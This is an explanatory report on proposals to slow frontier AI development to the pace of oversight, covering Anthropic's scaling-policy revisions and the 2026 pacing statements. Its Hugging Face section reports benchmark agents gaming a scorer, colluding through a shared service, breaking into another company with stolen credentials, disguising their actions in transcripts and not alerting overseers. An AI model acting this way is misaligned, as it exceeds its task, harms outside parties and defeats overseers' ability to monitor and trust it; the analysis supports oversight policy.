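# Setting the Speed of Frontier AI Development by the Capacity of Oversight

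## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Some AI researchers, companies and policymakers propose that developers build more capable AI models only as fast as evaluators can understand them and safeguards can control them. If that oversight falls behind, developers should slow down until it catches up.

The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its supporters use "pacing" to mean deliberately choosing a rate of progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adopted the word in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

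### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the stages of building an AI model. In pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the network gradually learns patterns that let it process new material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can depend on people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser or a memory store so it can carry out long tasks as an agent.

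Capability can rise at any of these points. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. Some existing rules use thresholds on training compute, which miss gains from computing power used while answering. Companies also use models internally, where outsiders see little of them, so a rule that applied only at public release would come late.

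### What oversight consists of

Oversight capacity is how much model capability evaluators, monitors and safeguards can assess and keep under control in a given time.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. Evaluators separately test for propensity, which is whether a model tends to do the harmful things it can do. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers to find weaknesses. A developer can then assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a given use. These methods all rely on samples of the model's behaviour, which have become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

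While a model is running, monitoring software reads its inputs, its outputs and often its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and flags or blocks what looks dangerous. How well this works depends on monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. Monitorability can get worse if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, because the model can learn to write reasoning that misleads.

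Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse, theft or loss of control. They include filters, monitoring, security, training a model to refuse harmful requests, and sandboxes that keep an agent from acting on the outside world. None of them is reliable alone, so developers layer several. One crowd-sourced exercise produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Human review isn't sufficient by itself either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that approval is a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome.

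Companies do much of the oversight of their own models. External overseers include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and auditors, who check a company's conduct against its own policies or an outside standard. Outside teams often have limited access, though they sometimes find what insiders miss. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with roughly the access of an employee.

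### The rule in symbols

Suppose that capability C and oversight capacity O had a common scale, so that O = 80 meant that evaluators and safeguards could handle models up to level 80. The gap between them is

G(t) = C(t) − O(t)

and the rule says that C may not grow faster than O:

dC/dt ≤ dO/dt, or equivalently dG/dt ≤ 0.

Sienicki and Sienicki call G the capability–control gap, and they warn against reading too much into whether it widens or narrows. A steady gap may have been too wide from the start.

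| Start (C, O) | Added each quarter (C, O) | After a year (C, O) | Gap during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 | 10, 10 | 140, 120 | stays at 20 |
| 100, 80 | 5, 10 | 120, 120 | falls from 20 to 0 |
| 60, 80 | 10, 5 | 100, 100 | rises from −20 to 0 |

A developer that starts 20 points ahead of oversight and then matches its growth obeys the rule all year, while running models beyond the range that oversight covers. If it halves its growth, it closes the gap, but it still runs such models for the twelve months this takes. A developer that starts at 60 breaks the rule every quarter, even though its models stay within the range that oversight covers.

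A workable rule therefore also needs a condition on levels, requiring the gap to stay within some boundary. If the boundary is set at zero for simplicity, the developer that began at 60 can grow faster than oversight for a year. Once both reach 100, it can add only the 5 points a quarter that oversight adds. The condition on levels thus becomes a speed limit when the gap reaches the boundary. Conversely, if the gap starts within a fixed boundary and never grows, the developer stays within it.

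O can also fall. Evaluators may discover that a model had been recognising their tests, which means they can vouch for less than they thought, even though the model hasn't changed. C then has to come down. A company can lower it by taking away some of the model's tools and permissions, because what a model can bring about depends on these as well as on its training.

The arithmetic assumes a common scale, but there is no agreed one. Some companies have begun to put numbers on one side or the other. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable, and the choice of scales and weights changes both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to move. A single score can also hide a weakness in oversight. If filters against biological misuse improve a great deal while monitoring of coding agents doesn't improve, the average oversight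 score rises even though the agents are no better monitored. Sienicki and Sienicki expect that in practice an assessment would keep separate requirements for different kinds of failure.

A cruder comparison, based on time, needs no shared unit. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems with the time it takes to assess and respond to a change. If a company makes such a change every six weeks and a proper response takes ten weeks, unexamined changes accumulate. This gap proves little by itself, since existing restrictions may cover the change, or the company may hold back the new version until the response is ready.

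### Speed limit, pause, ceiling

A pause stops capability growth. A capability ceiling allows growth up to a fixed point. A speed limit ties growth to improvements in oversight, so growth pauses when oversight stops improving and resumes when it improves again.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws a related distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for halting progress and "green-lighting" for approving further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks it misleading to picture restraint as one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability and that developers have a realistic chance of meeting.

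One reason to tie delay to progress in safety is that a year without such progress only postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which might prevent many deaths and some catastrophes. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year for humanity. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, waiting another year would be worth it if that cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects a reduction of that size to be easy for some years, though maybe not for decades.

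Carlsmith cites Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal as an example of something close to a ceiling. The proposal is to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build AI tools instead. Carlsmith suspects such tools would deliver less than their advocates hope.

Amodei uses slightly different terms. He says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable. The essay lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing as separate principles for legislation, so his speed limits have a narrower target than the general rule about C and O.

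The phrase has another sense, in which nobody chooses the limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researchers Cotra and Narayanan debate whether the outside world slows AI down anyway. Narayanan argues that it does. An AI agent that books travel, for example, has to learn from failures in real use, which take time to accumulate, and people don't like being test subjects. Progress is slower still where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan would count it as evidence against this view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, if simulations became truly convincing, or if an agent could reliably do someone's shopping, however slowly and expensively. Cotra worries that companies will make most of the progress they need using simulated environments and their own internal use, then apply the resulting AI almost exclusively to further AI research.

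If Narayanan is right that AI spreads slowly through the economy on its own, a deliberate limit would seldom slow it further. But natural limits are unlikely to slow AI research in the same way, because much of it is code, the data are on the company's own machines, and a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defined its full form as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic said that this had not happened yet, but that AI was already speeding up AI development, and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021 to 2025 average. By September, Amodei described the process as starting to happen across the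 industry and as the main cause of drastically faster progress since roughly the summer.

The danger for the rule is that growth in capability (C) may come to depend on C itself. Suppose capability and oversight (O) both start at 100. Oversight gains 10 points every quarter, while capability grows by 10% every quarter because each model helps to build the next. Both reach 110 after three months. Capability leads by 146 to 140 after a year, a gap hardly anyone would notice, and by 314 to 220 after three years. Much of O also grows only as fast as institutions can act. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

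Steady compounding is an assumption, though. Sienicki and Sienicki break the loop into steps: AI assists research, somebody validates the improvement, and the improvement has to matter for later research. Experiments, chip production, data, budgets and company decisions can each delay the loop, and further improvements may get harder to find. An eightfold rise in code measures only one input, and research may have sped up much less. Oversight can also compound if AI models take over part of the safety research. Carlsmith considers this very important because human safety researchers are too few and too slow, but adds that even AI researchers need enough time at each stage.

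### Carlsmith's three factors

An earlier essay of Carlsmith's supplies a framework in which to place the proposal. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, names three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

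The essay describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers must be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

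A speed limit is a form of capability restraint, and the other two factors, safeguards and evaluation, determine where it lies. The symbol O combines them, which hides a practical difference. Suppose a developer's safeguards hold up to level 100, but its evaluators can locate that threshold only to within 15 points. A careful developer would then stop at 85. Better evaluation would let it go further without any change to the safeguards, and overconfident evaluation could take it past 100.

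Anyone who wants to put the rule into practice has to answer four questions:

- What sets the limit? It might be a test result, a quantity of computing power, a fixed delay or somebody's judgement.
- What do people measure, and does it track capability, oversight or only a stand-in for one of them?
- Who judges whether oversight has kept up: the developer, an outsider with access, or a government?
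- What happens when oversight lags, and can anyone make the developer slow down?

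## Company rules to pause when safeguards fall behind, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI twice raised the idea of limiting the pace of AI development. In February, it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to train new models, and might need independent review before they start training. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* a collective agreement to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability to a certain rate. A new international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would back the agreement with inspections and audits.

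A cap on computing power would still let a developer speed up by finding better algorithms. Capping capability instead would prevent this, but it would require an agreed scale for measuring capability, and OpenAI didn't propose one. It also didn't say what the rate should be or when the limits should begin. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the February statement to one from an oil company that carries on as usual while promising to behave very well once climate change becomes a crisis. He suspected that such a company would always find that the moment hadn't come yet.

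### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out the conditions under which the company would pause development. It dealt with catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

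| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, but too unreliably to be useful (Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time) | Basic security, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for ASL-3 |
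| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has low-level autonomous capabilities | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; automatic detection of misuse; red-teaming by experts who fail to get seriously dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

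This was a condition on levels, as described in the previous section, so capability could grow at any speed as long as the safeguards covered it. Because the two had no common scale, Anthropic paired each dangerous capability with particular safeguards.

A training run can pass a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. For example, if the danger begins at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come by 396 units, before it reached 600.

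In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it hadn't fully followed this scheme. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no method for predicting the buffer with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The revised policy dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

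### From a test result to a pause

The last version with the pause commitment was 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The procedure ran as follows:

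1. Staff compare a new model with the last one that they assessed fully. If it is at least four times ahead in effective compute, or six months' worth of other improvements have accumulated, they begin a full assessment, which should take about a month.
2. They test the model without its safety training, since refusals would hide what it knows. They also give it the kind of tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford.
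3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the model is far enough below the threshold. If the evidence doesn't establish this, Anthropic acts as though the model had crossed it.
4. Anthropic must then meet two ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard covers misuse. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by criminals, terrorists or corporate spies, though not by states that target Anthropic specifically.
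5. If Anthropic can't meet a standard at once, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on the subject or moving the weights to an isolated network.
6. If interim measures don't suffice either, Anthropic withdraws the model from use or, where the problem is security, deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any equally or more capable model until it meets the security standard.

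Whether Anthropic had to pause training thus depended only on its protection against theft. If its security was good but its misuse filters were inadequate, it could keep training more capable models but couldn't release them.

In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic didn't need to pause. But it couldn't settle how dangerous the models were. By February 2026 it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and still found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

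### Davidson's speed limit

Tom Davidson proposed in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) that policies like Anthropic's also limit the speed of AI development. Davidson worried that AI would accelerate software improvements, which need no new chips and are hard for outsiders to see.

The proposal's danger threshold is AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Suppose a company used to halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability every 12 months. At triple speed, it would do so every 4 months, an eightfold (2³) reduction each year. Anthropic's original testing schedule was tied to fourfold gains in effective compute. Better algorithms alone would take two years to produce that gain at the earlier pace and eight months at triple speed.

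Davidson wanted companies to act before that point. One warning sign would be three years' worth of progress at the old pace within 18 months, if AI was plausibly the cause. Because progress might jump suddenly from double to triple speed, companies would also test whether a model could do a range of AI research tasks by itself. If progress sped up that much or a model could do those tasks, the company would pause unless it had strong protections, including security that could withstand attacks by a state and a responsible outside organisation that had to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

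The speed limit was another of these protections. A company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its existing processes, and commit not to go faster. If its evaluators needed three months to examine a major advance, for example, it might have to space such advances three months apart until it had more evaluators or better methods. Davidson argued that if progress were faster, tests and outside approval might not keep up, dangers nobody was testing for would be more likely to appear, and whistleblowers might have too little time to speak up. A public limit would also reassure other companies that they didn't have to rush.

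Davidson offered all this as a rough research note, gave no figure for the limit, and ranked it below security, alignment and outside sign-off. The limit also had two large exceptions. A company could exceed it if the company would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and could write a new policy with a higher limit. Outside sign-off would constrain a company more, but it would require access that outsiders mostly lacked. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the US and UK government institutes tested models only before release and had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used internally.

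### The revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Until then it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of competitors from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

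| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Restrict or withdraw the model; pause training if security falls short | Delay only in two competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended to the industry |
| Lowest threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
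| Stronger safeguards for the future | Required at set thresholds, though mostly undefined | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which Anthropic grades itself |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

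The remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, such as those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models and can all make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise therefore applies if even one close competitor cannot make that argument.

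One of Anthropic's reasons was that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. It had also expected the thresholds to produce agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, and governments to act on that agreement. But the test results were ambiguous, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put the next safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

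Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he was giving a personal view. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

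Karnofsky also argued that the threat of a pause was distorting the measurements. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but this is a serious objection to any rule under which the people who interpret the test results would also be hurt by a bad result. Anthropic responded by removing the penalty, while Davidson's outside sign-off would move part of the decision away from the company.

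### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the 2023 version allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The commitment had therefore been conditional for some time, but Anthropic had advertised it as unilateral, and people had reason to believe that.

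Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, whereas a report that calls the risk high but justifies going ahead would draw much less attention. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages further loosening. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that a wider retreat was under way by July 2026, though that doesn't establish that Anthropic's revision caused it.

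Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had focused on future catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm that current models can do. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

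Despite their worries, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind or used the escape clause when the time came, and that using the clause would have tempted it to understate the risk. They preferred that it admit the problem openly and publish more.

### A limit that a company sets, measures and enforces itself

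The policy changed what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without a policy very like it, because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. The reports that replaced the pause have also disclosed unflattering facts. The August 2026 report, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources went unmonitored, and training that had exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure.

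But Anthropic could also change its rules as its models came close to triggering them. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, so the test results probably didn't prompt it. Even so, outsiders had little way to tell whether a revision was well-founded or just convenient. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, its eighth revision in under three years.

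Anthropic followed its rule when it described the burden as reasonable, but dropped the rule before it could require a pause of months or years. The voluntary delays that Anthropic announced later in 2026 were much shorter. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that such a policy will not lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic can fairly answer that it changed the rule publicly, before it had to break it.

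Outside checks on Anthropic have grown a little. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external review of the company's Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't make Anthropic slow down.

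## The September 2026 call to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, arguing that less careful companies would set the pace if it did. On 28 July, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies took the same problem to the US government by publishing a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

### What the July statement asks for

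The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

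In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, on the first day. By September there were 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

The AI workers didn't ask any company to slow down, and they didn't specify a rate of progress, how to measure it or who would judge it. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause. A government-backed body could check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules.

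The request was modest enough to attract signatories with very different views, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies must coordinate to slow. Ilya Sutskever, now head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Around the same time, Sam Altman was asked whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Altman said he wouldn't use that word but saw a need to "pace it".

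The statement also had opponents, who wanted AI to advance quickly. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, pointed out that the pace they had in mind was extremely fast by historical standards but still not all that fast. Much of the disagreement is about forecasts, because someone who expects AI to automate its own development could accept a large slowdown and still end up with more progress than these opponents hoped for.

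### The Hugging Face incident

The statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The fullest independent account of the break-in is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In early July, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proved it had got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased research model. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation.

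The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave each other messages through an internal service they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent became a coordinator that sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

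Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer or alter the record. METR believes OpenAI had never built this check.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. They had reached the open internet and used stolen credentials, among other things, to enter the company's systems. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. According to Nolan, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the source. OpenAI later deactivated the research model.

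OpenAI then let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for six days in July and August. OpenAI had no legal duty to do so, as Platformer noted. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, whereas early reports had described an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers.

They also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its access. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

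About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages where an agent disguised what it was doing. All the cases METR saw were small, but overseers rely on these transcripts to find out what agents have done.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and left much of the work to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact anything non-public, though METR said that the report disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers also admitted that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the episode,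 which had lasted less than a week.

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported both. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he thought should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

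The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also reported similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

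METR's findings support the part about misalignment. The agents knowingly exceeded their task, worked together and tried to hide what they had done. The date is much less certain, and Amodei offered it as a worry rather than a calculation. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

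Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. A sceptic could therefore argue that OpenAI simply ran a bad test, by setting impossible tasks and leaving the agents a way to communicate, and that it should repair the sandbox and carry on. But OpenAI had thought the agents were isolated, and it took days to realise that they weren't. Capability had passed what oversight could cover, and OpenAI didn't know it. The sceptic's objection does affect how long the delay should be, because repairing a sandbox might take weeks, while Amodei was hoping for a year or two.

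He proposed to gain that time in three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training | Each company; Anthropic committed itself immediately |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Companies in democracies, with government support |
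| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to how hard compliance is to verify | The US and other democratic governments |

The middle row contains the speed limit. The word "unchecked" suggests that companies could go faster where evaluators had confirmed that safeguards were adequate, which is close to the rule that capability may grow only as fast as oversight. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. Embedded evaluators, whose work the next section describes, would make it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic was therefore providing for checks on a limit that companies had not yet agreed on.

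### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks calls to slow down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cheating. Studying them to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and they used that time to work on alignment.

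This assumes that safety research becomes more productive as models become more capable. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that it does, at least for some questions. Researchers in 2023 couldn't have watched a thousand agents organise themselves to deceive a scorer, because no model was capable of it.

However, much safety work doesn't require capable models to study. Companies can improve their security against theft, governments can pass laws, and evaluators can hire and train staff, all of which takes a long time. Karnofsky thought protecting models from states might require a pause of years, and a company that had slowed down in 2023 to begin that work would be three years further along. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. So a slowdown in 2023 would have been somewhat useful, though he could fairly reply that few governments or companies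 would have made much use of it before the danger was visible.

If more capable models are always better to study, someone in 2028 could dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive and recommend waiting again. The argument therefore needs a reason to stop waiting, and Amodei's 6-to-12-month forecast provides one. The best time to slow down is when models already show the failures that matter but can't yet do catastrophic damage. The summer of 2026 looks like such a time, but nobody knows how long it will last.

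How much a slowdown of a year or two would achieve depends on how much safety research is needed. Suppose that critically capable models are one year away, and that making them safe requires three years of research at the present rate. A two-year slowdown would let researchers finish the work instead of completing only a third of it. But if the work requires 20 years of research, the same slowdown would take them only from 5% to 15% of the way.

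Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, noted that Amodei himself admits researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

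Amodei's claim about the extra time could still be true. A delay that cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% would reduce it greatly, even though 10% is far from very small. Unfinished research also has some value if each result removes one way for things to go wrong. That seems true of failures like the one in July, where proper isolation, solvable tasks or quicker detection would each have helped. It may not be true of superintelligence, where one unsolved problem might be enough to cause disaster. Amodei needs an argument on this point, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that he tends to assert that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it.

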